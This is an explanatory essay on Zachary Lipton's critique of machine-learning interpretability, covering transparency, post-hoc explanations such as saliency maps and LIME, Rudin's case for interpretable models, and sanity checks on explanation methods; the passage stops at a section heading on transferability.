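# Lipton's critique of model interpretability and the question of transferability

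## What Lipton objected to in claims about interpretable models

Interpretability in machine learning is, loosely, the degree to which people can understand a model or its predictions. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016, revised 2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued that researchers were calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that they wanted several different things from such models. One was transferability, meaning that a learned skill keeps working in unfamiliar situations. This raises the question of whether transferability is part of being interpretable or only a reason for wanting interpretable models.

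### Training, testing and shift

Lipton focused mainly on supervised learning, in which engineers fit a model to inputs paired with their correct outputs so that it can predict the outputs for new inputs. For example, a model fitted to a large collection of CT scans, each labeled with a diagnosis, can estimate the probability of cancer from a new scan.

To test how well a model has learned, practitioners shuffle the examples and split them at random. With 10,000 photographs, they might use 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. Lipton takes generalisation error to be the gap between performance on the two parts. A model that gets 98% of the training photographs right and 95% of the test photographs has a gap of three percentage points. (Many textbooks use the term for the expected error on new data itself.) A small gap is good evidence that the model has done more than memorise its examples,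 but poor evidence of how it will perform on photographs from elsewhere, because a random split gives both parts the same source, frequencies and coincidences. Such test photographs are called in-distribution. If P is the distribution behind the examples and Q is the distribution of the data the model is used on, the test score estimates performance on P, and is a guide to performance on Q only to the extent that P and Q are alike.

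The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes an image classifier trained on a dataset whose only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier might learn to call everything orange a basketball. It would still do well on the held-out images, since those contain no other orange objects either, but it would mislabel orange fruit in pictures from a greengrocer's. Those pictures are out-of-distribution, and the difference between them and the training pictures is a distribution shift. Shift can also happen gradually, as when an online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes change while its recommendation model still reflects last year's purchases. Domain generalisation is the task of predicting well in a setting that supplied no training data, such as labelling the greengrocer's pictures after training only on pictures from gyms and sports shops.

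### The case that the term is ill-defined

The essay grew out of a narrower complaint that Lipton made in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015). Writers kept presenting linear models, which add up weighted inputs, as the interpretable alternative to neural networks. Lipton doubted that the large linear classifiers used in practice deserved to be called interpretable, and he acknowledged in passing that what counts as interpretability was "a fraught topic".

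A year later, Lipton made the aside his main argument. He observed that many authors declare their models interpretable as if it were an axiom, without defining the term or giving any further argument. He saw two possible explanations. Either everyone agrees on what the word means but no one has managed to write it down, or the word is ill-defined and claims that rest on it have "a quasi-scientific character". To decide between them, he looked at the reasons authors gave for wanting interpretability and the model features they thought provided it. If there were an unwritten consensus, both should show some agreement. He found both diverse and sometimes in conflict, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas.

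The conflict is clearest in the properties that authors thought made a model interpretable. Some meant that a person can grasp how the model works, while others meant that it comes with an explanation after the fact, which need not reveal how it works. Human decision-makers meet only the second standard, because they can usually give reasons for a decision but no one can inspect the workings of the brain that produced it.

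In a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) collected more senses of "interpretable". Some authors mean that the model is simple. Others mean that every parameter has an intuitive meaning, or that the output moves in only one direction as an input rises. Sometimes the only evidence of interpretability is an attractive picture. Lipton then asked whether a linear model is interpretable. He answered that it is if this means being simple, that it may be if this means giving verbal reasons and a technique is added to do so, and that it is "decidedly not" if this means explaining what dynamics in the world the prediction depends on. The answers are nearly reversed for a human decision-maker.

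Lipton's two alternatives leave out the possibility that different groups of researchers each have their own clear definition. Variety across the literature would then not show confusion within any one paper. Part of his evidence is still relevant, because the researchers he criticized had not stated their definitions, and an unstated definition does not help readers from other groups. But he argued from examples and did not count how often this happened; a count came ten years later.

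### What people want when they ask for an interpretation

Lipton thought the various motives for seeking interpretability had something in common. The usual scores for a supervised model require only its predictions and the correct answers. Someone who has those scores and still asks for an interpretation presumably wants something the scores don't measure. He attributed this demand to a mismatch between the formal objective, good performance on a test set, and the real consequences of using the model.

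One source of mismatch is that nobody knows how to write certain goals as a formula. A hiring algorithm, for example, should serve productivity, ethics and legality together, but there is no known function that measures ethics. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that if people could write one, they might simply add it to the objective and consider the problem solved. The other source is shift, in which the training data may represent the conditions of use badly, or the model's own decisions may alter those conditions and make its later predictions less accurate.

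Lipton argued in 2017 that linear models, like neural networks, fail to tell essential correlations from spurious ones, yet critics blame the failure on the opacity of deep learning. An interpretation may therefore be the wrong remedy. If borrowers insist that whatever decides on their loans must understand what a loan is, no interpretation technique could make a supervised model meet that requirement.

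Lipton infers from the demand for interpretability that some goal is unmet, but this is only a reasonable guess. As he allows, a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. The thesis is still useful because it turns a vague request into an answerable question about what the test score fails to measure. Lipton sorted the answers he found in the literature into five aims.

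- Trust is confidence that the model will do well by the goals that really matter, or comfort in handing control to it. A police force might trust a crime forecast to be accurate and still not trust it to correct for racial bias in the data, or for the way its own forecasts send more officers to the same neighbourhoods.
- Causality is the hope of learning what brings about what in the world. A regression that ties thalidomide to birth defects gives scientists a hypothesis to test, though the association alone does not establish the cause.
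- Transferability is the hope that a learned skill keeps working in unfamiliar situations.
- Informativeness is usefulness to a person who will make the decision. A diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases.
- Fair and ethical decision-making is assurance that decisions meet ethical standards. Courts use predictions of reoffending when they decide whom to detain, and an accuracy figure gives little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race.

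Some of these aims require little interpretation of the model. Lipton notes that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model already meets that standard. A doctor who gets a list of similar cases learns something useful without learning how the model works. A method that serves one aim may not serve another, so a claim that a model is interpretable tells a reader little unless it specifies the aim.

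### Definitions, evidence and the price of transparency

Lipton asked that anyone who calls a model interpretable first give a specific definition of the word. If they mean that people can understand how the model works, they can show this directly. If they mean that the model can be explained after the fact, they should state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanations achieve it. Lipton had started from the claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks, which is true under some definitions and false under others.

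Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match people at complex tasks. He added that building transparent models to win doctors' trust now might get in the way of better health care later. He therefore argued that anyone giving up predictive power should be sure that the desire for transparency is justified and is more than a concession to "institutional biases against new methods".

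In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, called it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability". Her position is closer to Lipton's than it sounds, because she denied that a trade-off is inevitable and he warned about cases where one exists.

The disagreement has practical consequences in medicine. *Stop comparing spells*, an article defending mechanistic reasoning, imagines two models that predict cardiac arrest in intensive care. One uses five physiological variables with a clear rationale and catches 75% of arrests. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that are hard to interpret fully and catches 85%. The article's first reply is that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the interpretable model. That may well be true in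 general, but it doesn't much help a hospital that has to choose between the two models this year.

Newer work supports Rudin. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) built language models that match equivalent opaque ones while meeting their conditions for interpretability. They call the trade-off an artefact of model design. The strength of this evidence depends on whether one accepts their conditions.

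### Later attempts at a definition

Researchers now have sharper definitions of interpretability than Lipton had in 2016, but they have not agreed on one. When a paper uses the word "interpretable" without defining it, its meaning is therefore hardly clearer to readers than it was then.

Within a year, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the best-known early attempt to define interpretability, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They defined it as the ability to explain or present something to a person "in understandable terms", and admitted that a formal definition of explanation was still elusive. They thought that most evaluation at the time came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers either showed that a system was useful and inferred that it must be somehow interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models,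 and then optimised within it.

Their account of why people want interpretability is close to Lipton's mismatch. They argued that the need arises when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, which is different from its being uncertain. An estimate of a missile's position is uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty, whereas a list of every scenario in which a complex system might fail would always be incomplete. When the problem statement is complete, or mistakes do little harm, people can do without explanations, as they do with machines that sort post.

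Because the definition was of limited use, Doshi-Velez and Kim focused on measurement. In the most demanding kind of evaluation, experts use the explanations to do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In a less demanding kind, lay people do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation. The least demanding kind replaces people with a formal proxy such as sparsity, which makes sense mainly once someone has validated the proxy with people. Researchers who adopt this scheme can work without settling what "interpretable" means, but the word then means whatever helped in the chosen task, and results from one task may not carry over to another. Two years later, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, still found "considerable confusion about the notion of interpretability".

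The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion from the same confusion. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argued that "interpretability" and related terms lack a precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, no one can judge whether a technical feature is a correct formal definition of it. She also argued that people usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they may be able to get in other ways. In her view, insisting on interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem. She recommended discussing the ends directly wherever possible.

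Lipton had also told researchers to ask what people want, but he expected the word "interpretability" to survive once authors qualified it. Krishnan did not demand its removal either. Pedeferri (2021), a summary of her article *Against Interpretability*, quotes her statement that it "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts". In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher took up the possibility this left open. They found the point that other solutions exist compelling, but saw it as no reason to stop defining interpretability, especially while people are conflating the terms. Their reply seems right as far as it goes, because a definition is still possible, though less urgent, if fairness can be achieved by other means.

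A formal definition followed in 2025. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complained that the informal ones give no guidance to anyone designing a model. Their own compares two routes from an input to an answer. Let m be the model, h the user's way of reasoning, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user, under that translation, if for every input x

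h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)).

Suppose m takes two numbers that describe a printed digit and returns a 1 or a 0. In the translation, the first number means "is it a one?", the second means "is it red?" and the output means "is it even?". For a zero in some other colour, the input is (0, 0) and m returns 1, which translates as "even". The user can also translate the input first, learn that the digit is neither a one nor red, and conclude that it is even. If the two methods agree on every input, as they do here, the user can stand in for the model.

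Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation, so interpretability is always relative to a user. They add that it comes in degrees, since the routes may agree on some inputs and not on others. Checking every input is infeasible, because even a ten-by-ten grid of black-or-white pixels has 2^100 possible inputs, roughly 10^30. They therefore require a small set of concepts that carries all the information relevant to the answer, so that the table to be checked grows with the number of concepts instead of the number of pixels. They describe the definition as "not universal".

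The equation makes the term "interpretable" more precise, but it also shows how little a model has to do to qualify. A classifier that calls everything orange a basketball satisfies the equation for any user who reasons about it by that rule. The user can predict its output on every picture, including the greengrocer's, where the output is wrong.

The definition has also changed. In January 2026 a largely overlapping group, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, argued in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that being able to predict a model's output is essential "but not enough", because a user may do so without understanding the model's internal behaviour. They added three conditions: the model should keep only the information the task needs, use concepts with the meanings people give them, and belong to a class of models that the user can reason about.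 By June, *The Standard Interpretable Model* used three premises instead of four conditions. In that paper, Barbiero and colleagues compare changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which yields a different but equally consistent geometry. They still call the formal conditions for interpretability "an open question".

Other groups use the same words differently. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use interpretability to refer to a model's structure and explainability to refer to its scientific content. Their sense of interpretability has nothing to do with domain knowledge, whereas Barbiero's groups require the model's concepts to match the user's. Gambhir and colleagues leave open whether their definitions are good.

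In July 2026, *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) proposed another distinction, reserving "interpretable" for models that people can follow by design and using "explainability" for analysis after training. Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, speak of post-hoc interpretability without treating it as a contradiction. Rudin co-wrote the position paper, which repeats Lipton's complaint that researchers build methods before they settle what the methods are for, and adds a count that he lacked.

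Moshkovitz and colleagues identified 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. About 56% claimed to test whether explanations match the model's behaviour, and 11% included a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand, a small sample for figures of this kind, and agreed with 88% of them. Lipton asked for a specific definition, which a paper can give in plain words, so the share that meets his demand is probably higher than 11%, though it would have to be much higher to count as common practice.

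Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners supports the same conclusion, but it is only weak evidence because the sample was small and self-selected. When asked about a recent project, 44.1% said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 23.5% had either not checked whether explanations matched the model or had assumed they did. About three quarters still found the methods moderately or significantly helpful.

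Moshkovitz and colleagues want authors to state a precise objective and make claims that an experiment could refute. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability should not wait for definitions to emerge on their own, even though theory has trailed practice in deep learning. Deep learning researchers could judge their progress by rising scores on common benchmarks, and explainability has no such signal.

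## Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divided the features said to make models interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else can be learned from it. For example, someone who can follow a model's arithmetic from input to output has a transparent model, while someone who receives a diagnosis with only a list of similar past cases has a post-hoc explanation.

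In 2016 Lipton cautioned that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation "is not absolute", because some techniques for analysing a finished model are meant to show what its parameters do, and so how it works. The 2018 version omits this caution. In *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, Mitros and Mac Namee (2018) presented the two categories as connected because researchers can apply post-hoc methods at different stages of a model's life. They also distinguished methods that summarise what a model has learned overall from methods that explain a single prediction.

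### Forms of transparency

Lipton's strictest form of transparency is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but Lipton thought that because human cognition is limited, judgments would differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

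Lipton noted that a model can be very large even when a single prediction takes little work. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. A full tree of depth 10 contains 1,023 questions, but any one case passes through only 10. At depth 20, the tree contains over a million questions and a case passes through 20. A person could check any single decision by hand but could not grasp the whole tree.

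Cynthia Rudin uses this gap in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She describes a lending model that denies a loan if any one of several conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades", or a recent delinquency together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The model might contain hundreds of conditions, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applies. An approval can't be explained by a single condition because it depends on every condition failing, but Rudin assumes that lenders need not justify approvals. A regulator looking for unfair rules would also need the whole list.

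Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might represent "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the association between an input and the outcome. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs do not meet this requirement. Lipton also warned that weights can seem more meaningful than they are. In his example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

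The following invented figures for 2,000 people show how this can happen.

| Caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| 65 and over | 128 of 800 (16%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone | 132 of 1,000 (13.2%) | 88 of 1,000 (8.8%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination predicts a flu risk of 8.8%, plus 4.4 percentage points for the vaccinated. If engineers add an indicator for being 65 or over, the refitted model predicts 6%, minus 4 points for the vaccinated and plus 14 points for those 65 or over. The weight on vaccination changes sign although the data are the same. Older people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu, so vaccination partly stands in for age in the smaller model. Each weight correctly describes its own model, but the first model's simplicity does not prevent a reader from wrongly concluding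 from its weight that vaccines cause flu.

Lipton's remaining form, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. Take a linear model with one weight, ŷ = wx, and two training examples in which the inputs 1 and 2 have the correct outputs 2 and 3. The squared error is

(2 − w)² + (3 − 2w)² = 5w² − 16w + 13.

This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 1.6. The problem is convex, which roughly means the error surface is shaped like a bowl, so a procedure that keeps moving downhill in small enough steps reaches 1.6 from any starting point.

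The model ŷ = uvx, with two weights in a row, is about the simplest with the layered structure of a deep network. Every pair with uv = 1.6 fits equally well, such as (1, 1.6) and (−2, −0.8). Training that starts at u = v = 0 never moves, because the error surface is flat there even though the error is far from its minimum. The pairs with uv = 1.6 all compute the same function, but in a real network, with nonlinear steps and very many weights, two training runs can end in models that behave differently on new inputs. Lipton wrote that the training methods for deep networks are demonstrably powerful, but that nobody could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

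The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. A linear model with several inputs has a unique solution only if no input is an exact combination of the others, and Rudin points out that strongly correlated inputs can lead to very different linear models with the same performance. The guarantee also covers only finding the best fit to the training data, so a convex procedure may reliably find a model that labels every orange object a basketball.

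### Forms of post-hoc explanation

Lipton saw an advantage in holding machines to the same standard as human decision-makers, because engineers can then explain an opaque model afterwards without losing accuracy. He described four common kinds of post-hoc explanation.

Text explanations imitate the way people give reasons. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions in a game and another turns the first model's internal state into a verbal account of its strategy. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given. That training objective does not reward accurate descriptions of why the first model acted as it did, so the explanations may be plausible but wrong.

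Researchers use visualisation to try to see what a model has learned. One popular technique, t-SNE, draws a model's internal representations as a two-dimensional map on which similar items tend to lie close together. Another changes an image step by step to increase the activity of chosen units in a network. When Mordvintsev and colleagues did this, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals.

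Explanation by example shows which training cases the model represents as most similar to the new one. A tumour classifier could show the five training scans whose internal activations are nearest to those of the patient's scan. Doctors argue similarly when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

Local explanations describe what a prediction depends on in the neighbourhood of one input. The best-known kind for images is the saliency map. If S_c(x) is the score that a network gives to class c for an image x, the basic map is the gradient

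E(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x,

which contains one number for each pixel value. A value of 0.5 means that raising that pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.005. Software then displays the numbers as a heat map over the image. Lipton warned that such maps can mislead, since moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere.

Rudin objects that a saliency map shows which part of an image matters but not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a dog yields a map of evidence for "Siberian husky" that looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Researchers who display only the map for the correct class hide this problem.

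*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a different approach to local explanation. It works on any classifier because it uses only the outputs. Suppose a network gives an 80% probability that a photograph shows a guitar. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the network's probability for each altered version. It then fits a small linear model that predicts the probability from which patches are present. LIME presents the patches with the largest positive weights as the explanation.

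Let f be the original classifier, g a candidate explanation from a class G of simple models, and Ω(g) a penalty for complexity. LIME looks for the g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is an altered version of the input x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros showing which patches z keeps. The weight π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between z and x grows, at a rate set by σ, so altered versions close to the original count most. For linear explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues set Ω to infinity if g uses more than K patches and to zero otherwise. In their image example, K was 10.

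The fitted g is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a more complex one, and it needs to match f only near x. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that it can fail even there, in two ways. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no selection of patches can express the reason. And if f is strongly nonlinear close to x, even the best linear model may fit it poorly, though users can measure the misfit on the altered versions. The method can still be valuable for finding shortcuts. It revealed that a classifier that distinguished religious from atheist newsgroup posts with 94% test accuracy relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host".

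Lipton's 2018 revision was harsher about post-hoc explanation than the original. He added that discussions of text explanations had specified only their form, and that the literature had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. He wrote that visualisation also lacked a rigorous standard of correctness. He found it strange that LIME, whose selling point is that it works on non-differentiable models, was used mostly on differentiable ones, where it was unclear what it provided "besides a noisy estimate of the gradient".

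That last remark is somewhat unfair, since greying out a whole patch is a much bigger change than the tiny one a gradient measures. It is harder to answer his further point that the explanation depends on how one draws the patches and chooses settings such as σ and K, and that no one can say which choices are correct without a rigorously defined objective.

### Whether linear models are more interpretable

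After distinguishing these forms of interpretability, Lipton returned to the belief that had prompted his essay and concluded that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep neural networks. This claim is modest because it requires only that deep networks be more interpretable in some form, in some realistic comparison.

Linear models are more algorithmically transparent than neural networks, which Lipton considered uncontroversial. Which of the two is more simulatable depends on their size. A network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, while a linear text classifier may have a weight for each of 50,000 words. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to understand a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect each weight. If both models use the same inputs, however,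 the linear one is normally easier to work through, so Lipton's comparison is fair only if the linear model needs many more inputs to do the same job.

Lipton argued that linear models commonly trade interpretability for accuracy. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, whereas linear models often need elaborate hand-made features to match their performance. In a study of clinical time series, Lipton and two co-authors found that linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent neural networks only by using features that were no longer individually meaningful. Linear models can therefore lose decomposability, but deep networks have little clear advantage here, because decomposability also requires meaningful parameters and intermediate calculations, which raw inputs do not provide.

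Deep networks have their clearest advantage over linear models in some post-hoc explanations. A deep network learns internal representations that researchers can visualise, cluster or search for similar cases, and a linear model has nothing comparable. Linear models have the advantage in local explanations, since their weights already show exactly how the score responds to any change in the inputs. Lipton also conceded that linear models seem to have a better record in the study of the natural world, although he knew of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

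Lipton's claim holds mainly because of model size and learned representations. It is little help to someone choosing between a ten-input linear model and a large network that perform equally well, a situation Rudin thinks is common.

### Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and instead build models whose own workings can be understood. By "explanation" she means a second model that imitates the first. Such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, she says, because if it matched the original perfectly there would be no need for the original. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and users may not know which. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that complete faithfulness usually requires a complete description of the model, but they thought faithfulness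 near a single input was enough to be useful. Rudin's argument is also weaker against explanation by example, which does not try to imitate the model.

A surrogate can also match a model's predictions while using different inputs. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race. Someone using it could wrongly conclude that the model rates a person high-risk because they are black, even though race is not an input to the model. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts. She thinks "summaries of predictions" would be a less misleading name for such surrogates. Her objection concerns what the model computes, and a summary of predictions may still be a good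 way to find out whether a score treats racial groups unequally, which can happen even if the score never uses race.

COMPAS is also her main example of an unnecessary black box. It uses more than 130 factors, while a machine-learning method called CORELS produced a model that fits in a few lines. The CORELS model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of true and false positives. The shorter model is also harder to miscalculate. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of entering each of 130 factors incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

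This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but a weaker one against deep learning. COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that it did not come from machine learning and that its documentation suggests it would be interpretable if published.

Rudin's general argument starts from the set of all models that predict almost as well as the best one, which she calls the Rashomon set. A finite dataset often permits many such models, and different learning methods often reach similar accuracy on the same data. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory that would explain her experience, and she allows that the simple model may be hard to find. The argument covers only accuracy on the available data, so the models in the set may disagree about inputs from elsewhere.

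She adds that interpretability can help improve performance during development. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results led her team to correct errors in the data and false assumptions, which improved performance significantly.

Images are the difficult case, because a short list of pixels explains nothing. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a new photograph with typical parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the weighted similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes the group derived them from. The networks actually use these comparisons to choose the species, so the comparisons are not post-hoc explanations. But the network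 also learns what counts as similar, and people can't always tell why it matched two patches.

Rudin concedes that interpretability depends on the field, so there can be no all-purpose definition. She also concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build, that many organisations lack the staff to build them, and that some applications might require a black box, though she had not yet encountered one among high-stakes decisions. The rule she suggests covers only certain high-stakes decisions, and would bar organisations from deploying a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require them to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

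Lipton warned against "blindly embracing post hoc notions" of interpretability, especially when developers optimise explanations to satisfy subjective demands. He compared the danger to university admissions, where talk of leadership or originality has sometimes disguised racial discrimination. Lipton and Rudin agree that a plausible explanation may be false. Lipton responds by demanding evidence that the explanation does what its developers claim, while Rudin prefers interpretable models that don't need a post-hoc explanation.

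### Testing whether explanations depend on the model

One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network that has learned nothing. If the explanation looks much the same as the one for the original network, it can't have been describing what the original network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. In one, they replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on test images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

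Plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and after training on shuffled labels they still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

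After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of a network's layers, a map made by multiplying the gradient by the input still showed the outline of a bird, although the signs of its values no longer matched the original map. Since the input image is part of the product, its outline survives whatever the network does. A person judging by eye could easily have accepted the map as an explanation.

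*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Its experiments used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so they passed. A plausible reason is that an ordinary photograph often has one prominent object, which a good map and an edge detector would both pick out. Failing the original test is still a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that a method is useless on every task.

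*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea to other methods. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper reviews similar results in AI. For example, sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activations using a few features from a large set, have found apparently meaningful features in language models with random weights.

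Its own experiments concern probes, small classifiers that researchers train on a network's internal activations to detect a chosen property. Researchers usually compare a probe's accuracy with guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* instead compares it with the accuracy of probes on 100 randomised versions of the same network. If k of the B random versions do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

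p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

so the smallest possible value with B = 100 is about 0.01.

One experiment tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, represents the sentiment of film reviews. With 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones on any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than random networks. The last experiment used probes on Pythia-160m, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the difference from the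 random versions was statistically clear.

Random networks do so well because they still turn different words into different numbers, from which a probe can learn for itself that "awful" is a bad sign. The trained network may still contain the information. The paper makes this point about parts of speech, where much of the information is already in the word embeddings and survives random layers. A non-significant result also doesn't prove that BERT adds nothing on sentiment, especially since its advantage over the random networks grew in later layers. But the experiments do undermine the inference that when a probe succeeds, the network has learned to compute what the probe detects.

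Several explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and comparing it with random networks does not solve this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off B leaves the behaviour unchanged, so A seems to be the mechanism, but switching off A instead makes B seem to be the mechanism. Researchers can show that both components matter by forcing each one to 1 in turn when the input is 0, which changes the output to 1. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish between the candidate explanations.

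### When an explanation narrows down the model

An explanation may depend on the model and still give its recipient no reliable information about how the model behaves. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies this possibility mathematically for tabular data. A user starts with a class of functions that the model might belong to, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one input rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if, for some finite sample size, it has a positive probability of reducing the number of possible patterns of predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

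A linear function and a slightly wavy one illustrate the difference. If a user knows that a model of one input is a straight line, one prediction and the slope determine it completely. Now suppose that the model may have tiny ripples, as in 2x + 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). This function stays within 0.01 of the line 2x + 1, but its slope varies between −8 and 12, so the slope at a single point is not a reliable guide to the predictions elsewhere.

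Günther and colleagues proved that this happens with several popular methods.

- Gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its steepness. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change.
- SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees of limited depth.
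- Anchors are simple rules that cover the input and mostly give the same label. They are uninformative for trees of unlimited depth unless the rule holds without exception.
- Counterfactuals show a different input that would have received the other decision. They are uninformative for complex functions unless the method guarantees that the input is the nearest one, which practical search methods do not.

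The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, except that for anchors the proof requires rules that do not overlap.

This standard is demanding because it counts only what a user can rule out with certainty. A particular trained model may be much better behaved than the worst member of its class. Günther and colleagues also leave open what users could conclude with high probability. They still consider such explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, but they are concerned about legal and safety-critical settings, where people expect to draw dependable conclusions.

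The theorems partly support Rudin, since local explanations are dependable only when the model is simple in some respect. But for gradients, that simplicity means a limit on how sharply the function can bend. A network with millions of weights could meet that limit and still be far too large for anyone to simulate. Its developers could then make its gradients informative by telling users the limit.

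## What it would mean to count transferability as a form of interpretability

Whether transferability is a form of interpretability depends on what has to carry over to a new setting: the model's accuracy, an explanation of the model, or a person's ability to predict what the model will do. Lipton was writing about accuracy in a new setting, which he described as something people hope to gain from interpretation. Later surveys changed both the meaning of transferability and how it is classified.

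### Lipton's passage on transferability

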